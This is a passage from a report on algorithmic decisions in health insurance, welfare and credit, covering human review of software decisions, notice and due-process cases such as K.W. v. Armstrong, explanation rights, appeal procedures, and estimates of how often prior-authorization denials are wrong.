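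Staff in the two systems had different information. The hotline workers had heard the caller's account and could look up family records, so they had some basis for doubting a score. A Polish clerk mostly had the answers the computer had already processed. Michigan's staff, whose fraud findings were also often wrong, had little more than a mismatch between records.

### When a person improves the decision

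In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two working together. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who know a subject well are also better at judging when to ignore advice.

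A trial with 50 physicians illustrates the second case. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians who could consult a language model scored 76 percent on written diagnostic cases, while those with only the usual resources scored 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the second group, so the physicians who could consult it evidently didn't make much use of its good advice. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* reports that the model did help physicians significantly in a later trial about managing patients' treatment.

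Insurers should not let even a strong model refuse requests without a person reviewing them. The written cases contained everything the model needed, but real files leave out facts such as the stairs up to a patient's flat. A reviewer can learn about the stairs by telephoning the ward. If she only rereads the summary that the model used, she has little to add and might make the decision worse.

Reviewers also do better when they can check the advice easily. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify. Explanations from the software don't reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A link to the chart page that records the patient's fall would probably be more useful than a paragraph explaining why the program considers her stable. Training may help too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence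 Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes recent studies in which doctors seemed to benefit more from language models when they had training in AI or worked in a process designed for collaboration.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribed human oversight and argued that they fail in two ways. First, people mostly can't do what the policies ask, for the reasons the experiments illustrate. Second, the policies make flawed tools easier to adopt, because an agency can answer any objection to the software by pointing to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, the agency and its vendor can blame that person, who may have had little time and no real power to change the result.

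Green proposes instead that agencies bear the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case before the agency could go ahead.

One reply is that the law can demand oversight that works. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that merely telling staff about automation bias should not satisfy Article 14, because it requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". They propose that technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. This would answer much of Green's first objection if regulators enforced it, but Laux and Ruschemeier also describe how hard that would be.

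Others value human review for reasons besides accuracy. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness under the AI Act, notes that much of the literature treats oversight as a way to preserve human autonomy. A person facing the loss of her home care may reasonably want to explain her situation to someone who can understand what the loss would mean. An unseen reviewer who signs the refusal in a minute does not give her that chance.

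Green's proposal doesn't require removing human reviewers, which could make things worse, as Michigan's fully automatic fraud findings suggest. It would have required Michigan to show, before accusing anyone, that its procedure could identify fraud. Amsterdam did something similar when it tested its welfare model on live applications and then abandoned the model. Green is right that the organisation should have to show that its review works. The weakness of his proposal is that agencies and elected bodies can also approve things carelessly, as the Australian government did with Robodebt.

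### How many minutes a reviewer has

Anyone with two numbers can check whether real review was possible:

minutes per case = 60 × reviewer hours ÷ number of cases

Suppose an insurer's five physicians each spend 30 hours a week on review and together decide 3,000 cases in that time. They have an average of three minutes per case. If it takes 15 minutes to read a typical file and compare it with the coverage criteria, they can properly review only 600 of those cases.

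To give physicians 15 minutes per case instead of three, the insurer could hire 20 more of them, or it could let software approve the 2,400 clearest requests and have its five physicians review the remaining 600. If it then dismissed four of the five, the last one would again have three minutes per case.

At its peak, Robodebt sent about 20,000 letters a week. Spending half an hour on each would have taken 10,000 hours a week, or more than 330 staff working 30 hours each on nothing else. Cigna's reviewers reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too short to open a file.

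Averages can mislead in the other direction. Physicians who spend 21 minutes on one case in ten and one minute on each of the rest also average three minutes, and the short reviews may include most of the refusals. A regulator should therefore ask for the time spent on each refusal, which most software can record. The regulator can use these times to identify reviews that were too short to be proper, but not to confirm that longer ones were, because a doctor may leave a file open while doing something else.

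### What makes a review real

Research and the failures described so far suggest six requirements:

- The reviewer needs enough time for the hard cases. The organisation should set caseloads by how long it takes to read a file, and lower them if the software passes on only difficult requests.
- She needs the full file, not just the program's summary, and a way to get missing facts, such as a call to the treating doctor.
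- She must have the authority to reverse the result herself, which doctors in the UK's liver scheme lacked.
- Disagreeing must not count against her, as it could under naviHealth's reported 1 percent target. Managers can review her decisions for accuracy, but they should examine agreements with the software as often as disagreements.
- She should record her own judgment before she sees the software's. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that made people think first, including this one, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants liked these designs less, so staff may look for ways round them.
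- The organisation should regularly slip test cases with known answers into her queue.

Reviewers who record a judgment first can still learn from good advice. In the physician trial on changing decisions, 50 US doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered questions about treatment, and then saw recommendations from GPT-4. Their accuracy rose from 47 to 65 percent when the patient was a white man and from 63 to 80 percent when the patient was a Black woman. No group saw the advice first, so the trial can't show whether the order mattered. When a reviewer changes her answer after seeing the advice, the two answers also provide a record of the software's influence, and an auditor could check over hundreds of cases whether that influence led to better decisions.

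Airports already use hidden tests of this kind, projecting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage to see whether screeners notice. An insurer could take old files in which independent physicians agreed that the patient qualified, attach a false recommendation to refuse, and count how many its reviewers refused. If reviewers caught about 80 of 100 such cases, the margin of error would be roughly 8 percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether they are catching errors or just signing off on the software's recommendations. The test should also include correct recommendations, because reviewers who knew that every planted recommendation was wrong could pass by rejecting the software's advice whenever they suspected a test.

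## Reasons for a refusal and the route of appeal

If a human reviewer misses a mistake, the person who was refused has to find it herself. To do that, she needs to know which rule the organisation applied, which facts it used, what would have changed the result, and whether software was involved.

Suppose a plan stops paying for the nursing-facility stay of the woman with the broken hip because her file says she can walk 50 metres. If she can walk only five, she needs to see that figure to correct it. If the figure is right, she may still win by pointing out that coverage under Medicare's rule depends on whether she needs daily skilled care, not how far she can walk. Knowing what would change the result helps her choose evidence and may spare her a hopeless appeal. Learning that software was involved may not help her directly, but her lawyer can then ask how the company tested it and whether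 other patients lost coverage for the same reason.

Insurers' reports to the government are often much vaguer than this. In KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), "other" made up 36 percent of the reasons insurers gave for denying in-network claims, and administrative problems made up another 25 percent. The letters to patients may have been more specific, but regulators can't learn much from a reason reported as "other". Since 2026, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage and Medicaid plans to give a specific reason when they deny prior authorization for anything other than drugs, according to *AI for Prior Authorization Appeals* (2026), a guide from IntuitionLabs, an AI company that works with drug makers.

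### Rewriting a vague notice

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home. An assessor fills in a form about each person's needs, and software converts the answers into a yearly budget. In July 2011 the state sent notices of reduced budgets. Each notice, as quoted in *K W et al v. Armstrong et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2012), confirmed that the person was eligible, cited several regulations, and explained that the department calculated budgets from the assessor's form.

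The state attached the form and the calculation, but nothing explained why the budget had fallen. To find out, a participant would have had to dig out last year's papers and compare them line by line. A usable notice might read as follows, with invented details:

> Your budget for the coming year is $31,000. Last year it was $35,000. It fell because your assessor changed one answer. Last year she recorded that you needed total support with using the toilet, and this year she recorded that you needed some assistance. She relied on what your sister told her on 3 March and did not observe you herself. Our computer program allows less money for assistance than for total support. If the answer had stayed the same, your budget would still be $35,000. If the new answer is wrong, you can appeal by 14 May. A letter from a carer or doctor describing the help you need would be good evidence. You can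 have a copy of your whole assessment, including the scoring pages. We will keep your budget at $35,000 until we decide your appeal. You can get free help with your appeal by calling the number below.

This version includes the one changed answer, which most carers could check in a minute, and leaves out the formula, which few participants could use.

### Idaho's budgets and the Constitution

The US Constitution forbids governments from taking people's property without due process (a fair procedure), and courts treat benefits that someone already receives as a kind of property. Participants sued Idaho on this ground in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Judge B. Lynn Winmill restored their old budgets and barred further cuts until the state produced an adequate notice. Idaho argued that calculating a lower budget deprived nobody of property, but an appeals court upheld extending the order to everyone in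 the programme, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015).

Winmill rejected three versions of the notice. The third was close to acceptable, but it had a single box for changes that the assessor had "observed or verified". An assessor who relied entirely on someone else's comments could tick it without explaining anything, and the participant would not know what evidence to rebut.

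The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) contains the most important ruling, which addressed more than the notice. Idaho had at first withheld its budget formula as a "trade secret", according to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil-liberties group that represents the participants. Once the state had to disclose how the tool worked, the participants' lawyers could examine how officials had built it. Officials had started with 3,512 records but used only 733, because so many of the rest contained errors or gaps. One record showed a budget of $24 million, and one region was substantially underrepresented.

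State officials expected the tool to set inadequate budgets for 10 to 15 percent of participants, which is several hundred people. They had never checked how many budgets were too low, and a manager testified that lawyers had advised them to stop testing the tool during the lawsuit. Staff used to reconsider disputed budgets and raised 62 percent of them, but the state had abolished this step. People with the worst budgets were probably the most likely to complain, so 62 percent is not the tool's overall error rate.

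Participants who appealed then had to show that they needed more money for their "health and safety", a phrase that no regulation defined. If they failed, the state didn't tell them why. They also couldn't use the booklet in which the assessor had scored them, although a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let them look at the questions but not copy them, and hearing officers refused to order the booklet's release. Its publisher said that copying would cost it money and would let people prepare their answers.

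Winmill decided these questions with a test from a 1976 Supreme Court case, *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Under this test, a court weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. He found that the risk of error outweighed the publisher's concerns, which the court could largely meet by releasing only the relevant pages under a confidentiality order. He also held that the tool's unreliability itself violated due process. He ordered Idaho to plan for regular testing, a written standard for appeals, access to the booklet and a committed helper for every participant who appealed.

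This is a stronger result than the one in Arkansas, where the judge objected to how the state had announced its algorithm. But it did not quickly produce a good system. The parties settled in 2016, and National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* lists clearer notices and the right to copy assessments among the terms. Idaho later considered another assessment tool whose publisher also kept the manual from Medicaid recipients. A second judge ruled that this secrecy was also unconstitutional and, ACLU of Idaho (2023) reports, wrote that it "defies logic". According to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state still has no fair replacement, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the process.

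Constitutional due process binds governments. A private lender or insurer generally owes reasons only if a statute, regulation or contract requires them.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns someone down must either give her the specific principal reasons or tell her how to get them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must be the factors the lender actually scored, including any whose relevance is obscure, such as the age of her car. The law firm Venable (2023) cites the example of a lender that accepts references only from banks, which should write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references". The applicant can then see that a reference from a shop won't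 help.

In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, explained how these duties apply to AI. A lender can't excuse a vague reason by saying its model is too complicated to understand. It may not use a model if it can't give accurate reasons for the resulting decisions.

The CFPB withdrew this guidance in May 2025 along with 66 other documents. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the 2023 guidance on sample forms among them. Lenders must still give reasons for a refusal. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out that the withdrawal changed neither the statute nor Regulation B and its official interpretations, and that a court can still find the old reasoning persuasive (NCLC, 2025). A lender that stopped giving specific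 reasons would still be breaking the law, but the CFPB would be less likely to act.

The CFPB has since changed Regulation B, but the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) don't concern notices. The most significant, in force since July 2026, removes liability under the rule for practices that harm a protected group without intent to discriminate. Two organisations sued over the changes in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The change makes notices more important to applicants who suspect intentional discrimination, because they need clues about what the lender considered. But notices are also less useful when the reason they give, however clear, reveals a practice that the federal rule may no longer forbid.

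Some states are taking over part of the enforcement. Massachusetts reached a settlement with a student lender partly over AI models that could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. Place's *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (2026) reports that California's legislature passed a bill to strengthen enforcement. Colorado has adopted AI rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

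The Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If a lender relied on an outside company's report for such records, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the company so that the applicant can dispute errors with it. The Act also covers insurers, employers and landlords who use such reports, as the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) notes.

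### The EU right to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit. A court ruled in 2019 that this response was inadequate, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided the agency had already done enough.

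The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision about them. The explanation must describe, concisely and in plain language, how the company actually used their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far the result would have changed with different data. It also held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any discrepancy between the good score it sent her and the bad one it had used.

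Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The EU court ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Winmill's confidentiality order for the Idaho booklet follows a similar principle, but he had already found that participants needed to use the material at their hearings.

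CK's rights would have been stronger in some ways in the United States and weaker in others. A US lender must give or offer its reasons without waiting for a specific request about its model, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. In the EU, the company must explain how it used her data, but generally only if she asks, and only if the decision counts as automated under Article 22. It also took her more than five years after winning in Austria to get an answer about a €10 contract, and most people would have switched to another phone company instead.

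### What explanations of a score leave out

Companies commonly explain complex models in one of two ways. A feature-importance method estimates how much each fact raised or lowered the score, compared with some starting point. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have reversed the decision.

Feature importance can be useless to the person who receives it if it is measured from the wrong starting point. Idaho's program started one plaintiff, K.C., at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. These are the exact amounts each factor contributed to her budget, but they would not explain a cut if both were the same the year before. To understand the cut, she would need a comparison with the previous year's budget.

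People also can't tell what to change just from knowing how much each factor contributed to a refusal. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who earn at least $40,000 and have had credit for at least three years. A man who earns $35,000 and has had credit for one year fails both conditions, and a method that measures these contributions might attribute half of the refusal to each. If he gets a raise to $40,000 and applies again, the lender will still refuse him because he hasn't had credit for long enough. With more complicated models, the method may only approximate what the model did. The CFPB warned in its 2022 guidance that lenders must be able to check whether the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible with the least transparent models.

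A counterfactual would have helped this man, because it would have mentioned both conditions. But there are usually several ways to reverse a decision, and the company chooses which to disclose. Suppose a woman scores 590 when the cutoff is 600, and the program adds 10 points for every extra $2,000 of income and subtracts 10 for living in certain districts, including hers. The company could truthfully tell her that she would have been approved if she earned $2,000 more, or if she lived elsewhere, but only the second explanation might make her suspect discrimination. Regulation B partly addresses this by requiring lenders to disclose every factor that was a principal reason.

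In healthcare, people usually can't or shouldn't change the facts behind a refusal, so telling a patient that she would have qualified if she were weaker doesn't help her qualify. A counterfactual can still help her find an error, because it shows which fact mattered. It also shows a dishonest applicant what to lie about, which was part of the Idaho publisher's case for secrecy. Verifying important facts is a better response to that risk than hiding them from everyone.

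Neither method shows whether the rule is lawful or the model works well. Each Idaho participant could have received a perfect account of how the tool calculated her budget and still not have learned that most of the original records had gone unused. Individual explanations therefore work best when someone with more time and expertise can also inspect the whole system. The partial settlement in the Idaho case gave participants and the public the right to inspect and copy the state's budget methods.

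### The US health appeal ladder

A patient who thinks her insurer is wrong usually starts with an internal appeal, in which the insurer reconsiders its decision. Her doctor may also ask to speak to one of the insurer's physicians. This peer-to-peer review can settle a misunderstanding without a formal appeal. If waiting could seriously endanger her health, she or her doctor can ask for an expedited appeal.

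The next stages depend on her coverage:

| | Medicare Advantage | Marketplace and most employer plans |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for the first appeal | 65 days | 180 days |
| Insurer's deadline when care has not started | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | Usually 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| Independent review | The plan forwards the case automatically | The patient must ask, usually within four months |
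| Later stages | Administrative law judge, Medicare Appeals Council, federal court | Court |

Automatic forwarding matters because patients drop out at each stage of appeal. Marketplace insurers upheld at least 165,863 denials on internal appeal in 2024, while patients took at least 5,881 to external review, according to KFF. If insurers had forwarded every upheld denial, independent reviewers would have received about 28 times as many cases. Some would not have qualified, since external review mainly covers disputes that involve medical judgment. Still, a patient who has already lost one appeal, and may be getting sicker, should not have to forward her own case. Medicare Advantage patients still have to file the first appeal themselves, so forwarding does not help those who never file one.

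Taking an appeal to a judge is realistic mainly when a lot of money is at stake. Medicare, for example, sets a minimum amount in dispute for the later stages of appeal. Courts also tend to review the record from the earlier appeals rather than hear the whole case again, so a patient who leaves out her doctor's best evidence at the start may not be able to add it later.

### Whether care continues during an appeal

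A patient who appeals a refusal to start treatment normally goes without it while she waits. If the woman with the broken hip is already in a nursing facility and her plan decides to stop paying, she has a faster route. The facility must give her at least two days' notice, and she can appeal directly to an independent reviewer by noon on the day before coverage ends. The reviewer usually decides by the end date. If she wins, coverage continues, although the plan can issue another notice once it thinks her condition has changed. If she loses, she can appeal again, but she is responsible for the cost of staying in the meantime. At $400 a day, a further appeal that takes 14 days could cost her $5,600.

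Marketplace plans and most employer plans that decide to end an approved course of treatment early must generally keep covering it until they decide the internal appeal. Medicaid members can often keep existing services during an appeal if they ask quickly, in many cases within ten days of the notice, but some states can make them repay the cost if they lose. That risk could frighten someone with no savings into giving up the care even when her case is strong.

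### Why so few people appeal

Marketplace patients appeal fewer than 1 percent of denied claims. Some who don't appeal have nothing to gain, for example because the claim was a duplicate or because they know their plan excludes the service. But surveys and court records suggest that many people with a real grievance also give up, or never find out that they could appeal.

Lack of awareness is a large part of the problem. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40 percent of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, 51 percent were unsure, and 9 percent thought they did not. Awareness was lower among marketplace enrollees (34 percent) than among people on Medicare (58 percent). Only one in ten insured adults who had experienced a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal.

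Illness and disability make each step of an appeal harder. The Supreme Court observed in 1970 that an appeal takes "a degree of security, awareness, tenacity, and ability which few dependent people have". In Idaho, 859 participants had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative. Officials said each person's support team could help with an appeal, but nobody paid them specifically for this. A manager replied "I'm not aware that we do anything" when a lawyer asked how the state made sure that people without a willing volunteer could appeal.

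Penny Klossner, who coordinated services for participants, testified that she spent hours collecting documents, persuaded doctors and carers to give evidence, and prepared everyone for a hearing that usually took two to four hours. Families needed much longer to do this work because they didn't know the rules. None of her clients could have managed alone, and most couldn't read the notice. Her clients had severe disabilities, so their experience doesn't represent everyone's. But a person recovering from surgery faces some of the same difficulties, and the time limit keeps running while she is ill.

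Appealing a small bill may not be worth the effort, even for someone who is healthy and well informed. Suppose a patient has a one-in-three chance of overturning a $198 bill, like the one for the ovarian scan that Cigna refused to cover, and the appeal takes five hours. Her expected gain is $66, or about $13 an hour, so she may sensibly decide to pay the bill.

### How the appeal rate affects the savings from a denial

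A simple formula shows why this matters financially. Let c be the cost of the care, a the share of denials that people appeal, w the share of those appeals that succeed, and h the insurer's cost of handling an appeal. The insurer avoids paying c unless the patient appeals and wins, which happens with probability aw. It spends h on each appeal, whatever the result. On average, a denial therefore saves:

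c(1 − aw) − ah

Suppose the care costs $10,000, patients appeal 10 percent of denials, 80 percent of appeals succeed, and each appeal costs the insurer $500 to handle. The average denial then saves the insurer $10,000 × 0.92 − $50, or $9,150. If patients appealed half of all denials, the success rate would probably fall, because the additional appeals would include weaker cases. At a success rate of 60 percent, the insurer would still save an average of $6,750 per denial.

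The result is different for small bills. If a claim is worth $198, an appeal costs the insurer $300 to handle and a third of appeals succeed, the insurer loses money on denials once patients appeal more than about 54 percent of them. It would lose money even on the appeals it won, because handling each one costs more than the claim is worth. In practice, patients appeal too rarely for this to matter much.

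The formula is an illustration, not evidence of any insurer's motives. It gives the same saving for a correct denial as for a false one, and it leaves out fines, lawsuits, lost members, poor quality ratings and the cost of treating a patient whose condition gets worse. It does show that the direct cost of the few appeals people file gives an insurer little reason to avoid false denials. Regulators have to give insurers that reason in some other way, or make appealing much easier.

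### Appeals written by AI

AI could make it easier to appeal a denial. A patient uploads her denial letter and medical records, and a program compares them with clinical guidelines and drafts an appeal. IntuitionLabs describes three such services. Claimable charges about $40, Counterforce Health is free to patients, and Fight Health Insurance lets people pay what they can, including nothing. Many people use a general chatbot instead, and doctors have similar tools designed for their work.

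Claimable says more than 80 percent of its appeals succeed, and Counterforce Health cites 70 to 75 percent. Nobody has audited these figures, and they don't show that the AI-written letters caused the appeals to succeed. Medicare Advantage plans already reverse about four in five appealed denials, while marketplace insurers reverse about a third. A company could report a high success rate just because its customers had the right kind of insurance or unusually strong cases. IntuitionLabs' guide cites no independent test comparing letters written with and without AI.

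The tools could be worthwhile even if their letters were no better than a doctor's. A patient who would otherwise have done nothing gets a decent chance of success for an hour's work. For the $198 bill, cutting the work from five hours to one raises her expected gain per hour from about $13 to $66.

Mistakes can reduce those gains. A chatbot may cite a study that doesn't exist or misstate a real one's findings, and a false citation gives the insurer a reason to distrust the rest of the letter. The chatbot also usually lacks the insurer's current criteria unless the patient supplies them. Appeals may omit billing codes and other administrative details, as the AI-written request letters in the earlier test did. The patient should check every reference, and her doctor should read the letter before signing it. To protect her privacy when using an ordinary chatbot, she can leave out her name and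 member number, then add them to the finished letter herself.

Access is likely to be uneven, because these services help people who know they can appeal, have their records and feel comfortable with the technology. Klossner's clients would have had little use for them without someone to operate them. Hospitals could reach more patients by drafting an appeal whenever an insurer refuses a request, and asking the patient only for permission to send it. That would also spare doctors some paperwork, although they would have to spend more time checking each draft than some insurers' doctors spend on denials.

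Widespread use would also change insurers' behaviour. In the $10,000 example, doubling the appeal rate from 10 to 20 percent, with the same success rate, cuts the average saving from $9,150 to $8,300. The financial deterrent is modest, but twice as many patients get their denials reversed. If insurers don't hire more reviewers, everyone may wait longer, including patients with urgent cases. If they use AI to answer the letters instead, one program may write the appeal and another the reply, both working from the same incomplete file.

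A randomised trial could show whether an AI tool for appeals helps patients. A hospital could offer the tool to a randomly chosen half of its patients with denied requests and give the others its usual help. It should then compare how many people in each group received the care and how long they waited. The comparison should include people who never appealed, because the tool's main effect may be on whether people appeal at all.

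## How often denials are wrong

Nobody knows what share of insurers' denials are wrong. Insurers report how many requests they deny and how many denials they reverse on appeal, but neither figure measures how many denials were wrong. Patients never appeal most denials, and hardly anyone has checked whether those were correct. The available data still rule out some answers, and one government audit gives a direct estimate.

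### The main datasets

The most complete figures cover Medicare Advantage. Insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million, or 7.7 percent, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). About a quarter of the denials were partial, as when an insurer approved 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the denials that were appealed.

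Since 2026, a federal rule has also required many insurers to publish their rates for the previous year. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the 2025 rates from 14 large companies whose plans cover about 71 million people. The rates exclude prescription drugs, and the overturn rates cover only standard (non-urgent) requests.

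New York publishes the results of external reviews, in which independent experts examine denials that insurers have already upheld on appeal. Joseph Dov Bruch and colleagues analysed 51,394 of these reviews closed between May 2019 and December 2025, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*. The reviewers overturned 46.7 percent of the denials. The rate rose from 38 percent in 2019 to almost 53 percent in 2025, Healthcare Dive reported.

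| | Coverage | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | All insurers | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025 | 6 large insurers | 12% | Not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, 2025 | 8 large insurers | 14% | Not reported | 47% |
| Marketplace plans, 2025 | 8 large insurers | 18% | Not reported | 43% |
| New York external reviews, 2019–2025 | 51,394 cases | Not reported | Not reported | 46.7% |

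The 2025 denial rates in the table are for standard requests. A study of four states found a 46 percent overturn rate for 2019 to 2023, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*. The study only weakly confirms the New York result because nearly two-thirds of its cases came from New York.

### Why the figures differ

The fall in Medicare Advantage's overturn rate from 80.7 percent in 2024 to 67 percent in 2025 may largely reflect a change in how KFF calculated it. KFF could combine all the appeals for 2024, but most insurers published only percentages for 2025, so it averaged those, weighting each insurer by its membership. For example, if two insurers have the same number of members, and one reverses 90 percent of 900 appeals while the other reverses 40 percent of 100, they reverse 85 percent of appeals overall, but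 weighting by membership gives 65 percent. The 2025 figure also leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers.

Denial rates depend on which services need approval. An insurer that denies 77 of 1,000 requests has a denial rate of 7.7 percent. If it stops requiring approval for 150 requests that it always granted, the rate rises to 9.1 percent, although it still denies the same 77 requests. In 2024, UnitedHealth Group denied 12.8 percent of requests and Elevance denied 4.2 percent, but Elevance received three times as many requests per member, so both denied about 13 requests for every 100 members. Centene, which had both many requests and a high denial rate, denied about 36.

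Overturn rates partly reflect the route of appeal. HHS OIG has suggested that automatic independent review encourages Medicare Advantage plans to review first appeals more carefully. In New York, insurers had considered every case at least twice before it reached external reviewers, so they had probably already corrected many of the obvious mistakes.

Overturn rates also vary by type of care. New York's reviewers overturned 78.4 percent of home healthcare denials but 45.1 percent of cancer denials. *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals* reports that patients seeking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, rarely won at independent review under Medicare's drug benefit. By 2025, about half of the unsuccessful appeals involved prescriptions for unapproved uses. A change in the mix of cases could therefore explain some of New York's rise, even if reviewers judged each type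 of case as they had before. Insurers may also have denied more people wrongly, or patients may have become better at arguing their cases.

The term "overturn rate" has more than one meaning. *Variation in medical claim denials* reports that Medicare Advantage plans initially denied 20.0 percent of hospital inpatient claims, had an overturn rate of 58.5 percent, and finally denied 8.3 percent. These figures are consistent only if the overturn rate is a share of all denied claims, including those nobody appealed. The 80.7 percent in KFF's 2024 data is a share of appealed denials, and would be about 9 percent as a share of all denials.

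### Between 17 and 99 percent of nursing-facility denials

HHS OIG's nursing-facility data from June 2024 cover 19 companies that enrolled 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members. The companies denied about 13,500 of 109,400 requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 2,445 of the denials, and the companies reversed 2,313 of those, according to a MedPage Today article republished in Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026).

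Insurers denied about 120 of every 1,000 requests. Patients appealed about 22 of those denials and won about 21. They did not appeal the other 98, so nobody tested whether those denials were correct.

Suppose that every reversal corrected a false denial and that insurers were right whenever they upheld one. If all 98 untested denials were correct, 21 of the 120 were wrong, or about 17 percent. If all 98 were wrong, the total is 119 of 120, or 99 percent. In general, if patients appeal a share *a* of denials and a share *w* of those appeals succeed, the limits are:

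lowest share wrong = a × w

highest share wrong = 1 − a × (1 − w)

HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* allows the same calculation for two more intensive kinds of care:

| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17–99% |
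| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13–82% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13–77% |
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9–98% |

Nursing facilities have by far the highest overturn rate, but not the most reversals per request. Inpatient rehabilitation has more because insurers denied 54 percent of requests for it. They reversed about 72 denials per 1,000 requests for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with 21 for nursing facilities. A regulator that ranked services by overturn rate alone would wrongly put nursing facilities first.

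These ranges are wide because most denials were never appealed. If the unappealed nursing-facility denials were wrong half as often as the appealed ones, about 56 percent of all the denials would be wrong, but nobody has evidence that half is the right fraction.

The other assumptions can fail as well. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, told Healthcare Dive that many denials result from paperwork problems. Suppose a hospital's first request doesn't mention that a patient cannot get to the bathroom alone, but its appeal does. The insurer's reviewer may have made a reasonable decision from the first file, but the patient was entitled to the care all along, so it was still a false denial. New paperwork therefore matters mainly for deciding who was at fault. If a third of the reversals happened because of new paperwork, reviewers made a mistake in at least 14 of the 120 denials, or 12 percent.

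A reversal doesn't always mean the denial was wrong. The patient's condition may have worsened since the first request, or the plan may have approved the request to avoid an independent review. UnitedHealth Group received 42 percent of the nursing-facility appeals and reversed all but about three of them (99.7 percent). A company that reverses nearly every denial may not be examining cases closely on appeal either, so its reversals are weaker evidence that any particular denial was wrong. The other companies still reversed about 91 percent of theirs.

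A denial upheld on appeal can also be wrong. Researchers at UMass Amherst studied denied claims for preventive care and other common services, and found that people with higher incomes were more likely to get a denial reversed. Some poorer patients with valid claims may lose because they are less able to argue them.

HHS OIG acknowledged that its data could not establish which denials were inappropriate. It plans to review a sample of the case files, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. That review should narrow the range of estimates for how often denials are wrong far more than another year of appeal statistics would.

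### What a random sample found

HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined 247 eligible denials, covering all types of care, from a random sample of denials issued during one week in June 2019. It estimated that 13.3 percent of denials (95 percent confidence interval, 8.9 to 19.3 percent) were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, the 15 insurers in the study would have wrongly denied about 85,000 requests in a year.

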